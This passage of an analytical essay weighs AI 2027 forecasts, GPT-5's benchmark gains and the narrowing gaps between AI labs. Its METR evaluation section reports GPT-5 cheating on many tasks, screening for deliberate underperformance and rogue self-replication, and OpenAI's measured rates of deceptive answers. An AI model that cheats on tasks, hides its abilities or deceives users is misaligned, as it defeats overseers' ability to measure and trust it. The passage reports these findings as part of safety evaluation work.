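Coding time horizons were harder to grade because the authors' April 2025 graph mistakenly showed a steeper path than their model predicted. Measured by the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time, progress ran at 1.04 times the speed of a central path from the model, but only 0.66 times the speed of the path on the graph. The most important technical trend was therefore on schedule compared with the model, but about a third too slow compared with the graph. The model is the better test of what the authors believed,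 though readers saw the graph.

The lowest score, 17%, went to "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. A takeoff depends on uplift more than on anything else in the list. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed the score mostly to a revised estimate of the starting point. The authors had overestimated how much AI was helping at the beginning of 2025, as they learned partly from a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, a grader explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project, uplift had reached about the level the authors originally thought it had started from. Progress may therefore not have been as slow as 17% suggests, but uplift, which was supposed to set off the takeoff, was still behind the scenario's schedule.

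Most of the predictions without numbers held up. Agents did appear mid-year, struggled to find users, and became far more useful for programming than for shopping. The authors conceded that programmers had instructed agents through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams less than predicted. They were also unsure how to count the episode known as MechaHitler. They had predicted that AI products would no longer misbehave so dramatically unless users provoked them, and this case involved both users' prompting and the model's own conduct.

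Accurate predictions for 2025 are only weak evidence that the rest of the scenario will come true, because plenty of people who expected no takeoff also expected better coding agents and higher revenue. *AI 2027* differed in claiming that automated research would lead to superintelligence within about a year, and nothing in 2025 could test that. It would have been more informative if progress in 2025 had fallen short of the predictions, because slow early progress pushes back the later dates.

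The group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become about 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. They also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecast was a third too fast in 2025, and correcting for that delayed the takeoff by one to three years, so it would take a much larger error to justify calling AGI remote.

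Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some outside check on these marks. It examines forecasts for 2025 from a survey meant to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of December, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. *AI 2027* erred in the same directions, with progress on the coding test below its expectations and revenue above them.

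By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The rise is not a clean measure of acceleration, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores it had missed badly, and had begun to estimate uplift inside companies separately from uplift outside them. Its largest error now concerned public attention, which had not increased in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The group had also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would combine the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power, but it saw no sign that this had happened. It was more accurate about the gap between the US and China, which it had predicted would be about six months and now measured at about seven.

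### The forecasters changed their minds, twice

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025. Early in 2026, tportal reported that the team now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The new dates seem closer to Lifland's view than to Kokotajlo's, since in February Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was still 2029. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, told the *Guardian* that many people had pushed back their dates that year after seeing how uneven AI's performance was. That unevenness was part of Sacks's case, and it evidently led some people who worried about AI far more than he did to expect slower progress.

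The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By November, after METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, the forecasts had moved earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave AI that could automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

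Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. Since the model had rated such a speed-up so unlikely, its forecasts deserve less confidence than their precise figures suggest. But the forecasts' instability also makes Sacks's verdict look hasty. He called them wrong while the forecasters were becoming more cautious, and about fifteen months later the forecasters had returned to their original year.

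### Cowen's endorsement and the war that hadn't come

Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, taking GPT-5 as evidence against the extreme scenarios and calling the replies to Sacks's post "rather unconvincing". He didn't say which forecast GPT-5 contradicted. He was probably right that it was evidence against those scenarios, but he endorsed Sacks's whole argument in his headline, "David Sacks is correct", without showing that GPT-5 should change anyone's forecast by much.

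Zvi disagreed and offered two analogies. In the first, someone warns in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers, and a critic announces in 1911 that the danger is passing because no war has come. In the second, people dismiss a November 2019 warning about Covid because by February 2020 nobody they know has caught it. He was mainly criticizing Gary Marcus, whose *New York Times* essay ran under a headline about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence breaking, but he went on to connect the same mistake with Krishnan and Sacks.

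The comparison is persuasive partly because of hindsight, since we know that war came in 1914 but not whether a takeoff is coming. A different comparison, such as with the predictions of mass famine in the 1970s, could make patience look foolish. Quiet years can also be evidence against a warning, depending on what was predicted. If the person in 1906 had put the chance of war at 10% a year, the chance of five peaceful years would have been about 59%. If he had put it at 50% a year, that chance would have been only 3%, and the critic of 1911 would have had a strong case against him.

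Zvi's argument is stronger because the forecasters had assigned very little probability to a takeoff by August 2025. His comparison doesn't show that the forecasts are right, and he didn't claim that it did. He thought full AGI in 2026 was unlikely enough to rule out in practice, and he considered median forecasts anywhere from 2028 to 2040 or later reasonable.

The forecasts will become easier to judge as their dates pass. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, *AI 2027* will have missed its most likely year, and its authors' November 2026 forecast will have failed more clearly, because they were much more confident in it. Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade.

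## Was GPT-5 only an incremental step?

Sacks wrote his post two days after GPT-5 was released, and he later used the model as his main evidence that progress was evolutionary. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on the best model OpenAI had released that spring, but an enormous one on GPT-4, its predecessor by name. The two comparisons imply nearly the same rate of progress.

### The release and its reception

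OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as several models under one name. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a fast model answers most questions, a slower "thinking" model handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them. Pro subscribers also got GPT-5 pro, which spends longer on each problem. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* reported that OpenAI named a successor for each of its older models. The fast model replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's everyday model, and the thinking model replaced o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 and trained to work through problems step by step before answering.

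OpenAI called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence" and reported record scores in mathematics, programming and health. Some of its largest reported gains over o3 were in reliability. OpenAI found that answers from GPT-5's thinking model were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about pictures, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they bear on Sacks's point that people have to check a model's output. GPT-5 reduced the need for checking but did not eliminate it. In a sample of conversations resembling real use, OpenAI judged 2.1% of the thinking model's responses deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3.

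Altman had encouraged people to expect more. The day before the launch, he told journalists that using GPT-5 felt like "talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", and he called it a "significant step" toward AGI (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that Altman had implied GPT-5 might amount to AGI. Zvi replied that Altman had said AGI could come fairly soon but had never said GPT-5 would be AGI.

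The launch went badly. OpenAI removed the menu that let people choose a model and retired GPT-4o, whose tone some early users preferred. They complained so loudly that OpenAI brought it back, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) recounted. The router also made GPT-5 hard to review, because two people could question "GPT-5" and get answers from models of very different ability. Zvi objected that Marcus had taken his examples of failure from the weaker versions. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* describes the release as botched but the models as clearly good, and adds that use of OpenAI's models rose afterwards.

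How big the step felt also depended on what people had used before. Goldman noted that GPT-5 gave ChatGPT's free users their first access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Paying customers had been using o3 for almost four months. Most professional reviewers were paying customers, so they were likely to see a smaller change.

### A smaller training run

The name GPT-5 also raised expectations, because each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much computing power in training as the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

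Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer refines it, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to teach models to reason during post-training. With these methods, tripling the computing power for post-training was at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training, and it took very little extra computing power because post-training was so small.

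Epoch illustrates the saving with a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could then beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with a much cheaper training run.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and built an even better model, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good training problems take a while to collect, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. Although the final training run was cheaper, Epoch estimates from projections reported in the press that OpenAI's computing costs for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

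GPT-5 is limited evidence about scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power and data, because a model trained with less computing power than its predecessor can't show what happens when a developer uses more. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He answered his critics that GPT-5 was surely bigger than GPT-4, the model he had compared it with, and that if OpenAI hadn't scaled up, that was even more reason to think the company knew returns were diminishing.

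His second point is a good one, because OpenAI had already tried a bigger model. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and the company seems to have been disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than one of Anthropic's models. So GPT-4.5 is a better test of scaling than GPT-5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much performance improves with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the estimate predicted, or better. Larger pre-training runs apparently still worked as well as before, but post-training had become a much better use of the money.

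Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at a hundredth of the cost of pre-training would catch up with it in eight months, and each further increase would then be expensive. Epoch therefore did not expect the pace to last much more than a year, and thought OpenAI would return to larger training runs. Altman seems to have had the same plan. Asked at the launch whether scaling still worked, he said that it "absolutely" did and would take "an eyewatering amount of compute".

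### The choice of baseline

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon allow comparisons between GPT-5 and both models that people had in mind. The time horizons here come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured older models on a larger set of tasks. Bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
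| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 (117–480) |

GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher on the index than o3, and its time horizon was about 77% longer. Compared with GPT-4, it scored 24.2 points higher, and its time horizon was 61 times as long. GPT-5 can therefore look like a small step or a giant leap, depending on the baseline. But o3 came out less than four months before GPT-5, and GPT-4 came out 29 months before it, so a fair comparison has to divide the gains by the time between releases.

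For time horizons, the natural measure of speed is the doubling time:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The ratio from o3 to GPT-5 is 214/121, or about 1.77. That is 0.82 of a doubling in 113 days, which gives a doubling time of 137 days. The ratio from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 61, or 5.93 doublings in 877 days.

| Comparison | Days | ECI points per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
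|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o3 | 764 | 10.2 | 149 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 9.4 | 137 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 10.1 | 148 days |

Progress from o3 to GPT-5 came at almost the same rate as progress from GPT-4 to o3. The months between o3 and GPT-5 made up 13% of the time from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and they brought 12% of the rise in the index and 14% of the doublings in time horizon. A line drawn from GPT-4 through o3 and extended to August gives an index score of 150.3 and a time horizon of 204 minutes, while the actual figures were 150.0 and 214. GPT-5 was an incremental step in that it was about as large as one should expect after four months.

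A line through two models can hide a change in the rate of progress, and METR's fits to many models show that progress sped up. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Projecting from o3 at these rates gives horizons of about 180, 220 and 293 minutes for GPT-5. Its measured horizon of 214 minutes is above the first, close to the second and below the third. However, some of these fits use models released after GPT-5, so nobody could have used those fits to judge it in August 2025.

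METR's figures were lower at the time because it was still using its earlier set of tasks. On that set, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, o3's was 94 and GPT-5's was 138. The doubling time was 204 days from o3 to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so METR's change of tasks altered the estimated speed of progress a good deal but hardly affected whether GPT-5 was on trend. Extending the line from GPT-4 through o3 gives 143 minutes for GPT-5 on the old tasks, about five minutes more than its measured horizon.

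Neither set of figures shows the jump that a takeoff would have produced, so Sacks was right about that. But neither shows a slowdown, which he would have needed to argue from GPT-5 that AGI was further off than people had thought.

### How far to trust the numbers

METR's estimates are so uncertain that the shorter comparison is almost useless by itself. If o3's true time horizon was at the top of its interval and GPT-5's was at the bottom, time horizons shrank between April and August. At the opposite extremes, they doubled every six weeks. The same calculation for GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a doubling time between 107 and 215 days, a range that is still wide but means rapid growth throughout. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty because METR gave the models many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised all their estimates. Still, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark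 METR* argues with some justification that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over a few months.

Part of the problem is a shortage of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's 2025 data included only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which that year's best models fell. The topics were public, so a company could train its models for them, even by accident. METR later doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

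*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected that March in how it fitted the curves used to estimate each model's time horizon. The software had penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

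The figures in the table above date from before the correction. If the correction cut GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, from 214 minutes to 171, and left the other two models unchanged, the doubling time since GPT-4 would rise only from 148 to 156 days, but the doubling time since o3 would rise from 137 to 226. This is a pessimistic case, because o3's horizon probably fell somewhat too. The sensitivity of the o3 comparison to this correction is another reason not to rely on it much.

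A horizon of two or three hours is also a misleading guide to how GPT-5 performed on any one job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could rely on it for some jobs of that length, but it might fail at others however often it tried.

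### METR's safety evaluation and the model OpenAI held back

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, in partnership with OpenAI, to judge whether this model or its near successors might escape human control. Because a model could hide its abilities by performing badly on purpose, METR used automated monitoring to review GPT-5's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that GPT-5 probably wasn't hiding its abilities, though the monitoring caught it cheating on many tasks.

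In a later evaluation, METR restated its main conclusion about GPT-5, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create dangers through automated AI research or "rogue replication", meaning AI systems that copy themselves and keep running outside human control. This is better evidence for Sacks than the mixed reviews were. A takeoff requires AI that can automate AI research, and an organisation that worries about that had looked for signs of danger and thought it unlikely in the near future. But METR limited its conclusion to small improvements on GPT-5. It also noted in its progress report that AI's ability to work autonomously might recently have been growing faster than the long-term trend. METR rightly saw low danger now as compatible with fast progress.

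GPT-5 wasn't OpenAI's most capable system, at least in mathematics. An experimental OpenAI model was among the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at July's International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company didn't include it in the August release. Zvi quotes a commentator called Prinz, who described it as a general reasoning model rather than a specialised mathematics program. Prinz thought OpenAI had simply given the famous name to a cheap, fast model. The company could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or waited another four months and used the name for the Olympiad model.

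If OpenAI had used the name GPT-5 in April, the step from GPT-4 would have been 21.3 points on the index and a 35-fold increase in time horizon, and people might well have called it a breakthrough. August's model would then have been a respectable "GPT-5.1". Progress would have been the same either way, so a good part of the disappointment came from the name.

A publicly released model therefore need not be the most capable one that exists, because companies also weigh cost, safety and demand when choosing what to release. This weakens any argument that judges the whole field by one product, but not by much, because contest mathematics is a narrow skill with easily checked answers, and Prinz guessed that the medal-winning model was only months from release. GPT-5 was still a fair guide to what OpenAI could sell over the next six months or so.

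### One set of facts, two readings

Evans wrote on 10 August that GPT-5 continued the steady improvement of language models and put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks, but wasn't really a "step change in capability". He was more interested in the router, which meant ordinary users didn't need to know what o3 or 4o meant. A week later he blamed the backlash partly on Altman's loose talk of superintelligence and partly on the name, since OpenAI could have called the model 4.6.

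Marcus was harsher. He acknowledged that GPT-5 was a step forward and made things up less often than earlier models, but he said critics had found baffling errors within hours, including mistakes in simple mathematics and absurd answers to old riddles. Zvi replied that the riddles were trick versions of famous ones, with different answers, and that GPT-5 solves the originals easily. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Zvi quotes, agreed that people could provoke such mistakes but thought the article would mislead readers about the model's mathematical ability.

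Zvi is right that a hand-picked failure is weak evidence of how often a model fails. But Marcus's examples still matter for AGI. A competent adult reading a riddle carefully will usually notice the changed detail, and a system that mistakes a new problem for a familiar one will need supervision in any job where new problems come up.

Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, thought OpenAI had over-hyped GPT-5 and mishandled its launch, but that the model was a reasonable improvement in line with the trend. Evans described it in nearly the same way. Miles, however, was alarmed by the trend itself, which he called "pretty nuts", and thought the world would change radically if it continued.

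The change may also have been easy to miss because it was spread over many releases. In a passage Zvi quotes, Epoch pointed out that OpenAI released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas AI companies released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone who had used these models as they came out had already seen most of the gain by August 2025.

A more basic objection is that the trend might continue without leading to AGI. In a comment on Zvi's essay, Thane Ruthenis wrote that after months of using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, he was more convinced than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI. He thought they lacked real understanding, however many tasks they could complete. But he also thought that if METR's trend held until models could do tasks longer than a month, they might transform the world within a decade anyway. Another commenter,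 Vladimir Nesov, wrote that models lacked the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He thought developers might be able to add it without much larger models, but that nobody knew how hard this would be. A benchmark trend can't settle that disagreement, because it measures the tasks models can do and can't reveal an obstacle that those tasks don't involve.

### What "incremental" implies about dates

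A simple extrapolation shows how much GPT-5 could change a forecast. One possible milestone is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. An AI that reached it would not be AGI, but companies could hand over much more work to it. Reaching it from GPT-5's 214 minutes would take about 5.5 more doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's fit since 2024) | December 2026 |
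| 131 days (since 2023) | July 2027 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 |

The choice of trend moves the date by 19 months, far more than GPT-5's own score does. At the middle rate, putting GPT-5 at the bottom of its confidence interval delays the milestone by about four months, and putting it at the top brings it forward by about five. Even if GPT-5 had done no better than o3, the delay would have been less than four months, provided growth then resumed at the old rate.

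A disappointing model could have mattered because of that proviso. If GPT-5 had only matched o3 because the methods behind recent progress had run out, growth wouldn't have resumed at the old rate, and forecasters would have had good reason to add years to their AGI timelines. One weak release would have raised that suspicion and several in a row would have been strong evidence for it, but GPT-5 wasn't weak by this standard.

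The way OpenAI had achieved its gains was a better reason to expect a slowdown than GPT-5's reception. If cheap post-training had driven much of the progress since 2024, that progress might slow once post-training became expensive. *METR Time Horizons* predicts such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027, although its median forecast for AGI is still about three years away. Sacks could have used this argument to defend later dates, but it would have committed him to a prediction that models released over the next two years could disprove.

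## Were the leading models converging, and would that count against AGI?

Sacks's case rested more on how close the companies' models were in capability than on GPT-5's scores. He was right that no developer had taken a clear lead by August 2025, and none had done so by November 2026, although some had fallen behind. But the gap between companies doesn't show how far any of them is from AGI.

### The gaps between companies

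Sacks didn't name the five American companies he counted at the frontier, but he presumably meant OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The table lists a leading model from each, plus one from China's Alibaba for comparison, with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

| Developer | August 2025 | ECI | Points behind | June 2026 | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
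| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.1 | 2.9 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 3.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 145.0 | 5.0 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | 5.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 17.0 | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |

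In August 2025, four of the five American companies and Alibaba were within six points of one another. Meta, the fifth American company, was 17 points behind GPT-5. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, which puts Meta more than a year behind, so Sacks should probably have counted four companies. The average gain since GPT-4 is lower, at about ten points a year, because nobody improved on GPT-4 for almost a year. The order of the other four American companies is uncertain because Epoch's ranges overlap. GPT-5's range is 147.3 to 156.3, and Grok 4's is 144.7 to 153.7.

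By June 2026 the leading group had narrowed to two developers. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, and the other developers in the table were at least six points behind, or about five months at the usual pace. xAI had gained less than two points since the previous summer. Meta set up a new lab with a new team after Llama 4 disappointed, and it gained more than 21 points in the year between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark.

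Two companies also led the September rankings from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on its Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests. The top six models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Meta's best model scored 48.

In October, Zvi reported in *AI #192* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on a new version of the index, although customers couldn't use the model yet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Two more releases followed within days. In *AI #195*, Zvi put Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Fable 5.2 at 65, and noted that Astra and Fable were tied on the ECI. The race had narrowed to two companies by the summer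 of 2026, but Google's return made it three by November.

The competition looks broader on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the ratings for March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two highest-rated Chinese companies in the chapter's list, had 1,449 and 1,424. The chapter describes performance at the top as converging, with four companies within 25 points.

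Elo ratings convert into an expected share of wins. If d is the difference between two ratings, the higher-rated model should win

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes, leaving ties aside. Anthropic's lead of 22 points over OpenAI therefore means that voters should prefer its answers about 53% of the time. Even its 79-point lead over DeepSeek means only 61%. For the questions that people bring to Arena, the leading models were close to interchangeable.

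xAI's two results are hard to reconcile. It was second on Arena in March, but the Grok model it released in April was nine points behind the leader on the ECI, or about seven months. Voters mostly judge single answers, and a model can write a pleasing answer without being able to repair a large program. Arena is probably the better guide to what ordinary users noticed. The ECI includes harder tests and is more relevant to AGI.

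### Who held the lead

Sacks said that companies kept leapfrogging one another. Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Seventeen models, counting Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026, and their median stay was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these stays, at 98 days.

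The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But the leading model often changes without the leading company changing. Three of the six longest leads, those of OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5, ended when OpenAI released another model. Going by the scores in Epoch's data, OpenAI held first place from GPT-5's release until June 2026, except for 23 days in November and December 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

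That is a much steadier lead than the word "leapfrog" implies, but it was also very thin. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher. Claude Fable 5 fell short of GPT-5.5 Pro by the same amount in June. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and warns that some of these differences are within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as new results come in. If it had counted only clear differences, there would have been fewer changes and somewhat longer leads.

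Other tests ranked the companies differently from the ECI, on which OpenAI led narrowly for most of a year. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic a clear lead, with Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55, although Fable was unavailable at the time. Sacks was right that no company had a secure lead. The evidence that companies constantly overtook one another is weaker, and he was wise to soften that claim on his podcast.

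### Open-weight and Chinese models

Sacks also expected open-weight models to stay close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI first estimated their average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the ECI. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four months and 8 points. In Stanford's figures, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026, and closed models held six of the top ten places on Arena.

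The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The lag was about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Some of the lag in hacking skill may be deliberate. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it wrote, in a passage Zvi quotes, that the model's ability to attack computer systems was "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". This doesn't explain the figure of six to seven months, which came from a different company's model, but a published model doesn't always reflect what its developer could build.

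Estimates also vary because "behind" can mean how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current level, or how far ahead the best closed model is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore about three months behind by the first measure and nine points behind by the second.

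GLM-5.2's score was 85% of Fable's, in the middle of the 80–90% range that Sacks had given for open models. But earlier that June the best open-weight models on the index had scored 44, or 73% of Fable's score, so a single release had brought open models into his range. What buyers can do with the models may matter more than their scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued that the open models of summer 2026 could do many of the programming jobs on which Anthropic had built its revenue. They contrasted these with DeepSeek's R1, which had caused a sensation in January 2025 but which, they wrote, nobody used for economically valuable work.

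Stanford reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". According to The Next Web (2026), in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. The percentage isn't very meaningful, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the American lead to 1.6% without changing how often any model wins. It is better to say that the ratings predict voters will prefer Anthropic's model to ByteDance's about 56% of the time.

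Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A developer's estimate of its own model is likely to be generous, so seven months is the more reliable figure.

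### How tests can hide differences

Models can look closer in ability than they are because every test has a top score. Zvi explained in November that scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Most benchmarks' questions vary less in difficulty than their designers think, so models quickly pass through the informative middle range. A few faulty questions can also make a perfect score impossible.

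The formula behind the ECI shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 160, and a, the steepness of the curve, is 0.2.

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Model at 150 | Model at 160 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (easy) | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| 155 (well matched) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| 180 (very hard) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |

The models differ by ten points in every row, or about eight months of progress. They look almost identical on the easy test and the very hard one, and the difference is clear only on the well-matched test.

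The ceiling on benchmark scores probably accounts for some of the reported convergence between the United States and China. According to crypto.news, citing Stanford's figures, American models led Chinese ones on major benchmarks by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023 and by 0.3 to 3.7 points at the end of 2024. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. By the end of 2024 the leading models were answering most such questions correctly, so the American models had little room to score higher. Chinese models did improve a great deal, but the ceiling exaggerated how much of the gap they had closed.

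Models are also reaching or approaching the maximum score on newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch, reported scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. A better model could only tie with it on ExploitBench. Companies that publish composite scores respond by replacing old tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 in June 2026 and 50 in September because the index had changed. The ECI handles this problem better than most measures because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty, but it still needs some tests that are hard for the best models.

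Public benchmarks can also make lagging models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The trends were similar, but the public benchmarks seemed to understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that held for the ECI, the four-month lag would be closer to eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model may do worse than the original.

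None of this overturns Sacks's observation, since the gap on the ECI was small in August 2025 and the index corrects for some of these problems. But models of quite different ability could also appear to be "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" if they all scored near the maximum on the same tests.

### Did the models specialise?

Sacks had also pointed to specialisation. If models were becoming specialists, the best one at mathematics should be mediocre at other things.

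Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering allow a direct test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra led overall in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167, although OpenAI had called Astra state of the art in software engineering at its launch. Sacks was therefore right to think that no model was best at everything. But Astra was still excellent at programming, and its three-point deficit equals about ten weeks of progress.

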